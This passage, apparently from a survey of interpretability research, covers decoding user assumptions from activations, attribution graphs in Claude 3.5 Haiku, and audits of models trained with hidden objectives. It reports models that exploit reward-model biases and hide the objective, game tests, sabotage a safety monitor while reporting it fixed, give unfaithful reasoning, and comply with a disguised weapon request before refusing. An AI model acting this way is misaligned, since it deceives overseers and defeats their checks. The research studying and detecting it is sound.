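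They then trained an activation reader, called a decoder, that takes the model's activations and a question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and answers in words. Its training examples covered 74 kinds of trait, including how often the user exercises. They kept only examples in which the model's behaviour matched the intended trait. The decoder could also answer questions about traits it had not been trained on, whereas TalkTuner needed a probe for each trait.

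On real conversations with people who had stated their gender, the decoder for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model identified it correctly 61% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the correct answer 56% of the time. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, which is the more relevant figure for a display of the model's assumptions.

The results were weaker for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The decoder gave the user's real gender 47% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Asking the model directly gave the right answer only 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the format of the question. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

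An experiment on the smaller model gave better evidence that the decoder tracks something the model uses. The researchers found 14 neurons associated with France and increased their activation while the model read messages from users who seemed to live elsewhere. The model became more likely to treat those users as French, and the decoder's answers shifted with it, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits.

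A model may not hold one stable assumption about its user that the interface can display. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. They found only two questions that revealed the smaller model's assumption about the user's gender without such a strong bias, and none for the larger model.

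### Training a model to list its readings

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to list the possible readings of a request and give a separate answer for each. Unlike the chat interface, this kind of display needs no access to the model's activations.

One of their examples is a request to a film database: "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model writes out each reading, followed by the matching database query. The two queries differ only by a pair of brackets but can return different films.

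| Film in the database | Budget applies to both genres | Budget applies only to thrillers |
|---|---|---|
| Horror film, 5M | Left out | Shown |
| Horror film, 20M | Shown | Shown |
| Thriller, 20M | Shown | Shown |
| Thriller, 50M | Left out | Left out |

The training data contained acceptable answers to each request but no descriptions of the readings behind them. Such data is fairly easy to collect, because people who interpret a question differently will give different answers. The model learned by reinforcement, with one reward for ambiguous requests and another for clear ones:

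reward on an ambiguous request = matching answers / number of acceptable answers

reward on a clear request = matching answers / number of answers the model gave

The film request has two acceptable queries. The model earns 1/2 for producing one of them and 1 for producing both, and it loses nothing by adding a third that is wrong. With only this reward, the model could list as many readings as the format allowed for every request. The second reward discourages this. On a clear request, the right query earns 1 by itself but only 1/2 if the model adds a wrong one.

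Saparina and Lapata trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and compared it with three others: the same model given only a prompt to list readings, a much larger prompted model, and a model fine-tuned on examples of readings and queries. The table shows how often each model found every acceptable answer to an ambiguous database request.

| Model | Requests like those in training | Requests from a different benchmark |
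|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, prompted | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| 235 billion parameters, prompted | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on examples | 58.8% | 9.1% |
| 4 billion parameters, trained with the two rewards | 74.1% | 49.1% |

The fine-tuned model seems to have learned the habits of one dataset, while the two rewards taught something that carried over to other databases.

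The method was less precise in conversations about a passage of text. The trained model found every acceptable answer to 61.0% of ambiguous questions, but on clear questions only 40.7% of the answers it gave were correct. It often treated clear questions as ambiguous, perhaps partly because three quarters of its training examples were ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety matters, giving too many readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That is reasonable for a single risky command, but people who get a list of readings for every request may stop reading it.

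The researchers also checked whether the stated readings fitted the answers. They took 30 ambiguous requests from each of the two main datasets, which gave 172 pairs of readings and answers, and three people judged each pair. The reading fitted the answer in 90.0% of judgments for the conversations and 91.7% for the database requests, even though the rewards depended only on the answers. In some of the failures, the model only paraphrased the request or wrote "The question is ambiguous". In others, it stated a sensible reading and then wrote a query that did something else.

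### One request, two displays

Someone who asks a chatbot how to get to Hawaii might want the fastest route or the cheapest. TalkTuner's panel might show that the model assumes the user is poor, which the answer probably wouldn't mention. The user could then change that setting and see whether the new answer includes a direct flight. But the panel wouldn't show that the model had taken the question to be about saving money, so the user would have to work that out by comparing the answers.

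A model trained to list its interpretations of a request might offer two flights, the fastest and the cheapest. The user could pick one without thinking about what the model assumed. But the list would not show which flight the model would have recommended if it had given only one answer, or that it would have based that choice on a guess about the user's income.

TalkTuner would not help with the film request, since none of its four traits determines whether the budget applies to horror films. A list of readings is more useful there, and an operator could make it more informative by running the original model several times and marking the reading it usually follows. Saparina and Lapata found that sampling many answers did not produce the full range of readings, which suggests that models tend to repeat the same ones. Training a model to write the list changes it, however, so its default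 reading may differ from that of the original model, whose behaviour the operator wants to predict.

### What people do with a display

Most displays of a model's internals are for specialists. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven, of which only three are for ordinary users. One is TalkTuner, and the other two show the chatbot's own character instead of its assumptions about the user.

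People can like such a display and trust the chatbot more without learning much from it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half saw a circular chart, computed from the model's activations, that predicted the chatbot's traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. They rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, and their trust in the chatbot averaged 5.60, compared with 5.13 among people who had not seen the chart. But they revised their instructions no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

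A later version had better results. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions and judged it again after a conversation. Some saw no chart of the model's activations, some saw a fixed chart, and others saw a chart that updated after each message. Both charts improved people's judgments by about a third of a standard deviation and reduced their overconfidence, and the updating chart worked better than the fixed one. The effect is modest, but it shows that people without technical training can learn something from activations if the display is well designed.

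A display of assumptions about the user has a more direct use, because users know their own age and income and can spot mistakes. But correcting an assumption in the display may not change how the model behaves. Choi and colleagues tried to change a model's assumption by adjusting its activations until the decoder gave a different answer. When the decoder read only one middle layer, its answer changed readily, but the model's behaviour changed much less. The behaviour changed more reliably when the decoder read every layer. After correcting a trait, a user can ask the question again to check whether the model's response has changed too.

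Choosing from a list of interpretations takes even less expertise. Before cleaning up a test folder, a coding agent could offer to delete everything or only the temporary files, and show which files each option would remove. If the first list included a test the programmer had written by hand, she would notice it without knowing how the agent works. This would help only if the agent listed the interpretation she had in mind and then carried out the one she chose.

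### The privacy cost

*Beyond PII* (Wang, Feamster and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 240 Americans and found that they were only slightly better than chance at guessing what a model can infer from their writing. Many also failed to block an inference when they rewrote the text. A display would show them what they had revealed, but some might not want to see it.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to conclusions a language model draws about them from their chat histories. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 conclusions drawn from their own histories. A separate program produced the conclusions, so they don't show what ChatGPT itself assumed. The participants were mostly curious, and their comfort averaged about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion.

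Some of these conclusions were wrong. One participant pasted a job advertisement into a chat, and the program treated a detail in it as a fact about that participant. Another objected to a lasting conclusion drawn from a single request: "I only asked you one time." Other conclusions were accurate but unwelcome, including one about legal records that touched on a participant's gender identity. Participants were least comfortable with conclusions they found both intrusive and surprising, with a comfort score of 1.74.

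Participants wanted to be able to correct mistakes, but also to keep some accurate conclusions from being passed on. Their average comfort rating was 3.75 for the chatbot's provider using the conclusions to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers using them, and 2.34 for outside tools that would act on the user's behalf. The participants were few and very familiar with AI, so these averages may not hold for the wider public.

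If the panel were hidden, the model would still make assumptions about users, but they would lose the chance to challenge them. However, a panel turns information scattered through the activations into labelled statements that a company can store, combine or sell. Huang and colleagues see this risk in their own proposal for a "Latent Mirror", which would let people trace and edit what an assistant has inferred about them over months of use. In their example, a user asks why the assistant keeps recommending low-sodium recipes and learns that it inferred a chronic illness from a symptom the user mentioned once. Huang and colleagues argue that people should have the right to see, correct and erase this information, because an advertiser could use it too.

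## Tracing a request through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has decided to look for. In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a method that traces a model's answer back through the steps that produced it, without specifying them in advance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model's features influenced one another and the answer on a single prompt. A feature is a unit that responds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas.

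### From neurons to features

Each layer of a transformer contains a small network that processes each token separately, and each neuron in that network computes a single number. A neuron would be easy to interpret if it responded to one concept, but many seem to respond to several unrelated ones. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Cammarata disputes this explanation, but Anthropic designed its method around it.

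Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how the team replaced neurons with features. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the small networks using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature compares the residual stream at one layer with a pattern it has learned. If the match exceeds a threshold, the feature is active with strength f; otherwise f is 0. An active feature adds a list of numbers, d, to the output of its own layer and of every later one. The imitation of the original output mₖ at layer k is the sum of these contributions:

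m̂ₖ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,ₖ

Training adjusts the patterns and the lists to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = Σₖ ‖m̂ₖ − mₖ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ fᵢ)

The first part measures how far the imitation is from the original. The second part penalizes the use of features. In it, ‖dᵢ‖ is the overall size of what feature i adds, and the researchers choose c and λ. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If c‖dᵢ‖ equals 1, a feature at strength 1 adds 0.76λ to the penalty, and a feature at strength 3 adds just under λ. One feature at strength 3 therefore adds a much smaller penalty than three features at strength 1, so the transcoder learns to describe each activation with few features.

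The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers labelled the ones they needed by reading passages in which each was active. Some features respond to a particular word, and others to something more abstract, such as a sentiment or a step in an argument.

### A replacement model

Replacing all the small networks with the transcoder produces a replacement model, a rough copy of the original that runs on features instead of neurons. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test was fairly demanding because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

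To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy so that its output exactly matches the original model's. They record the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. They also add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the features capture how the original works.

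With attention fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

influence = fₛ × wₛₜ

where wₛₜ measures how much one unit of the source's activity adds to the target's input. Suppose that a "Texas" feature has strength 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and that a "say a capital" feature has strength 3 and a weight of 0.5. They contribute 2 and 1.5, for a total of 3.5. If the Austin feature has a threshold of 3, it becomes active, but neither contribution would have been enough by itself.

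The complete graph for even a short prompt can have millions of these influences, so the researchers remove the ones that matter little to the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explanation. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so they group similar features by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed it with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorised a similar sentence.

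In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of some capital. The Texas and capital features together promoted "Austin". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

All this describes the replacement model. To test whether Haiku itself works this way, the researchers labelled and grouped the features, then changed the corresponding activations in Haiku. They suppressed a group by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength, which is a stronger change than setting it to zero.

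| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | Features that promote a capital weaken, while Texas features barely change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

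The last result is the most convincing, because the California features came from a separate prompt about Oakland and still worked in the Dallas sentence as the graph predicted. Some of the changes inside the model are weaker evidence, because the intervention method guarantees part of their agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

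The two-step route also appears in another model and without human labelling. *ADAG* (2026) notes that other researchers found very similar steps in Llama-3.1-8B, then repeats the analysis with software that automatically groups and describes the parts of the graph.

### Recognising a harmful request

Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because together they give off a toxic gas. The model therefore has to recognise the combination. Its refusals nearly always begin with "I", as in "I apologize", so the researchers could trace a refusal back from that single token.

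Lindsey and colleagues found that two kinds of feature contribute to refusals. Some respond to a specific danger, such as a hidden way into a computer system, and are active mostly in ordinary text. These feed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically when a user is talking to an assistant, and that promote a refusal. Dictionaries trained only on pre-training text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate dangers in pre-training, and that later training connects them to a general category of harmful requests. Similarly, Kwon's probes could identify what a sender wanted even in models without post-training.

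Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly influenced the refusals. These features fell into several loose groups, so an operator who monitored a single "harmful request" direction would probably miss some of what the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

Whether Haiku attempts a harmless question depends on a similar mechanism. Features for "can't answer" are active by default in a conversation, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When a user asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name suppressed the "can't answer" features and the model answered. A made-up name did not suppress them, and the model apologised. A familiar name can suppress these features even when the model lacks the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write.

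### A request the model recognised too late

When a user asked Haiku directly how to make a certain weapon, features for the weapon combined with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. These features activated the harmful-request features, and the model refused. In another test, the user disguised the weapon's name so that the model had to work it out. The model wrote the name, started to answer, and refused only in its next sentence.

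Separate groups of features each promoted a piece of the name, and the pieces came together only in the output. The model had no internal representation of the whole name before writing it, which fits the fact that it sometimes got the ending wrong. The graph therefore suggests that the model wrote the name without first working it out, understanding the request and deciding to comply.

Even with the name written out, the model did not refuse. Features for the weapon and for a how-to question were both active, but the model had not connected them. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active at only about 30% and 10% of their strength in the direct request. Then the model restated the request as the opening of its answer, and the features for making the weapon rose to about 80% of their usual strength. By then it was partway through a sentence, which it usually finished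 before refusing.

The researchers tested this explanation by activating one of the "making this weapon" features just after the model wrote the name. This activated the harmful-request features, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the weapon never made refusal the most likely response. The model had therefore failed to refuse earlier because it had not connected the weapon with the request to make it.

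In this case the model formed the relevant interpretation of the request only after it had begun to comply. A probe at the last position before the reply, where Zeng and Kwon took their measurements, would probably have found little sign of danger. Similarly, a coding agent could start deleting files before it has connected "clean up" with the fact that one of them is handwritten. There would then be no single answer to what the agent took the request to mean, because its interpretation would have changed between one token and the next.

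### An answer worked out backwards

Haiku's written reasoning can also misrepresent what it did with a request. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to multiply 5 by a cosine it could not calculate, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

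When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. When the problem was a square root that Haiku could calculate, it gave the correct result whatever the user suggested. So the model calculated the square root but tried to justify the user's answer in the first case, though its written reasoning looked like a calculation in both.

The researchers already had a good idea of what they would find when they chose this example. Lindsey's team also used features in an audit of a model with a hidden objective, where the outcome was less obvious from the conversation.

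### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they write that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Haiku is far less capable than the models of late 2026, and its graphs may be simpler than theirs.

Error nodes stand for everything the dictionary fails to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them, so a feature's absence from a graph is weak evidence that the model did not represent the concept. In about half of Haiku's rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the planned rhyme before the line began. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked a feature for the word.

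Attention is a larger gap because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model. The graph therefore shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In the cosine example, the graph can't show why the model relied on the user's answer. In the weapon example, suppressing one group of features made the model refuse outright when the researchers held attention fixed, but the model kept complying when they let attention change. The model's failure to connect the weapon with the request probably also happened in attention, so the researchers had to infer it by comparing graphs.

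In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that begins to fill this gap by explaining attention patterns in terms of features and adding them to the graphs.

A graph can also predict the right answer from the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, tested transcoders on a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. Such an error is unlikely to explain the two-step route from Dallas to Austin, because it removes steps rather than adds them. But it would produce a shortcut like the apparent one straight from Dallas to Austin.

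### Which instruction a reply relied on

Ordinary attribution graphs explain one token at a time, which is awkward for a long conversation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes graphs that treat each turn of a conversation as a unit. Its researchers wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction, and eight questions that each called for one of them. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" called for the paragraph about solving maths problems step by step. They measured how much of the system prompt's influence came from each paragraph:

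share of paragraph k = influence of its features / influence of all system-prompt features

With all three kinds of dictionary tested, the relevant paragraph had a larger share for each of the eight questions than for a neutral question.

The test was artificial, because the researchers designed each question to match one paragraph. But a similar test could help explain the upload by the OpenAI agent that was supposed to report only on Slack. If the Slack rule had almost no influence on the decision to upload, the agent had probably lost track of it. A large influence would be harder to interpret, because the agent could have considered the rule and disregarded it, or taken it to cover something else.

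Researchers outside Anthropic can now build attribution graphs, but only for models whose weights they have. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, reports that several groups have re-implemented the method and that an open-source library supports small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

### Two laboratories change priorities

By then, two leading interpretability teams had moved away from trying to explain everything a model does. On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it considers critical to making advanced AI go well. Its researchers now choose a measurable task that stands in for such a problem and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the chain of thought. They develop more complex ones only when those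 fail.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) defends the change with an example from Anthropic. In work on whether a Claude Sonnet model knew it was being tested, simple steering had worked better than complex methods. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had also lost faith in the original goal. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

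Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the previous year had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than the failure of the older approach. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were thinking and why they acted as they did. The team also wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens and predict how training will affect a model. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for these purposes as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.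 Some of the team's newer tools turn activations directly into readable text.

The success rate of one prompt in four helps explain the change. In a study like the Haiku one, researchers can drop a prompt that yields nothing and try another. But someone investigating an incident has to explain that specific one, usually in a much larger model and after a much longer series of actions.

Anthropic still does basic research. Lindsey lists the science of how models think and generalise among the team's priorities, and in May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026, *Circuits Updates*) were studying which features will change a model's behaviour when steered.

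### The case for the older programme

Important discoveries are hard to plan for. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had them. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might never have started.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects to how the pragmatic approach measures progress. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but researchers compare the results with those of methods that skip it. Projects survive if they beat the simpler methods on some measure, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The weapon example supports this worry. A probe for harmful requests, applied after every token, might have shown that Haiku recognised the danger late, but it would not have revealed that the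 model had represented the weapon and the request separately without connecting them.

The strongest new evidence for continuing comes from work on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find a circuit in an image model that became a standard example of superposition. He now thinks he misread it. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The figure depends on how strictly one defines a single job.

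His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. An AI system then wrote short descriptions of neurons based on its own experiments. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

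*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests why neurons looked so confusing. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the Bible. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its effect on the output, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

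If these findings hold for the leading models, researchers could trace a request through a model's own neurons without training a dictionary of millions of features. There would also be no error nodes, because nothing would have to imitate the original model. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs. Readable neurons would also not explain attention, which is probably where Haiku failed to connect the weapon with the request to make it.

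## An audit of a model trained with a hidden objective

Researchers who explain a model's behaviour can rarely check whether they are right. To create a case with a known answer, a team at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then challenged four groups of other researchers to identify it. Three groups succeeded, and the team published the results in March 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

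### A model that tries to please its graders

In post-training, developers often use a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. A reward model can have biases, so the model in training may earn a higher score without giving a better answer. Marks's team wanted a model that would look for such opportunities. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B in the same three stages:

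1. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for answers that end by recommending a film.
2. They trained it on conversations to exploit most of these biases. They held back five, so the model had read about them but had never earned anything by exploiting them.
3. They had another model try to extract a confession, then trained the model to prefer answers that concealed the objective over answers that revealed it.

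The documents also gave the model a motive for secrecy. They claimed that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

The replica also exploited the five held-back biases, which it would have ignored if it had only picked up a collection of odd habits. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models favour. When a user asked for a recipe, it interpreted this as a request for a recipe that a grader would score highly.

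The third stage changed how the model explained its behavior. In one test, a user asked why it had written a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before the third stage, the model cited a bias in the reward models used to train it. Afterwards, it said it found the format helpful, although it still exploited reward-model biases as often as before.

### Four ways to look for the objective

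The groups in the original audit knew nothing about the objective or the training. Three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and failed to find the objective. This comparison can't show whether access to the internals or the data mattered more, because the successful groups had both.

An auditor who only watches the model's behaviour might notice needless decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote without suspecting that they all come from the model's beliefs about its graders.

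Direct questioning fails because the model has trained against it. Marks's team had more success when the model was not speaking as an assistant. If it wrote the user's next message instead of its own, it revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. If it completed a text about an assistant that strangely kept putting chocolate in recipes, the figure was 11.4%. Even low rates can be useful to a patient auditor. If each sample reveals something with probability p, the chance of at least one revelation in n independent samples is

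1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1.2% per sample, a hundred samples would give a 70% chance of at least one success, and at 11.4%, twenty samples would give a 91% chance. But both techniques almost never worked on the replica once it had learned to conceal its objective, so an auditor can't rely on them.

Features offered another way to look for the objective. Marks's team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, but had trained it partly on the planted documents, so its features partly reflected that data. Sheshadri and colleagues tried an autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. Among the 20 most active features on their training prompts, they found one that responded when the replica recommended films, encouraged people to vote or exploited other biases. It also responded to the planted documents. However, in the original Llama the same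 feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who relied on its usual meaning might have ignored it. The researchers already knew the objective, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who did not.

The fourth route was to search the training data, which contained documents describing the very biases the model exploited. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives the best indication of how much this helped. In it, an AI agent repeated the audit many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to success. Anthropic had used this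 audit while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other models.

### Having the data and having a description of it

These results are evidence that knowing how a model was trained can help explain how it interprets requests. An auditor who has noticed the model adding chocolate can search the training data for "chocolate" and find a document explaining why a model might add it.

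An auditor could not run such a search on a description of the training. Someone could truthfully say that this model was trained on documents about AI research and then on conversations with users, and the auditor would learn almost nothing. The writer of a description chooses what to include, so it is least likely to cover an influence the developer never noticed. An auditor who has the data can look for things the developer did not think to mention.

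This dataset was unusually informative, though. Ordinary training data includes rewarded examples but rarely a document explaining what a model might conclude from them, so an auditor who searched a normal model's training data for "chocolate" might find only recipes.

As in the experiments with inoculation prompting, the data alone did not determine what the model learned. Sheshadri and colleagues trained two versions of the replica on the same documents, then trained one to imitate high-scoring answers and the other to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The version trained only to imitate was worse at extending the objective to the held-back biases.

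According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), independent evaluators rarely if ever receive a company's training data, access to a model's internals, or even basic documentation of how the company trained it.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

An audit of one model can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and hostility to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. Before the training not to confess, the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The stronger of the two methods reduced both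 rates to 2% or less.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. It made up to ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A second model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model prompts the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
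| A second model writes openings that the target's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's activations. They may work partly because they indirectly search the training data. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had it write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training data. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version of the model, while none of the tools for inspecting activations helped.

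Those tools did better on some other models. On one model hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle, an activation reader that answers questions. But it succeeded 15 times when a second model wrote openings for the target's answers. Across all the models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points.

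### The right evidence and the wrong verdict

Several tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One *AuditBench* model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. The summaries described this plainly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

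Steering models towards honesty also misled the agent, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent never used text completion, a useful tool, in two thirds of the runs that offered it, which helps explain why having a second model do the work made such a difference.

People can still be better than agents at recognising important evidence. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it. One of them, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed. An auditing agent tested these models and two harmless ones in about 2,100 conversations, but its summaries and average scores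 exposed only one saboteur. Most of the evidence against the other two was lost when the agent combined individual conversations. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations correctly classified all five models within two hours.

A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might learn more from the same evidence, but the limited research so far is discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 assess claims about the behaviour of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, with and without tools that read Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 relative to reading the transcript alone, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Barez and colleagues likewise report that activation oracles have not clearly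 helped investigating agents.

### Are planted objectives too easy to find?

In all these audits, researchers had planted the behaviours, usually by briefly training the model on a single subject. Outside such experiments, a model might acquire an unwanted objective gradually, from millions of examples about other subjects.

Short training on a narrow subject does leave obvious traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of models before and after such training. An agent could identify the general subject of the training from the differences for 91% of the models. Broader training of the kind used to make chat assistants left few traces or none.

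Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the doubt more directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to train small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then measured how often an investigator could identify the quirk with an activation oracle.

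| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All seven direct training methods, on average | 41.1% |
| Examples worked into the model's original post-training | 10.8% |
| Imitating the answers of another model that had the quirk | 16.3% |

Working the examples into post-training is the most realistic of these methods, and it produced some of the models that were hardest to interpret. The best results also depended on comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many leading models have no natural counterpart to compare with. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

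One reply is that easy tests are still useful. If a tool can't find an objective that left obvious marks, there is little reason to expect it to find one that left fainter marks. On this view, *AuditBench* can't prove that a tool would work on a real model, but it can identify tools that probably wouldn't.

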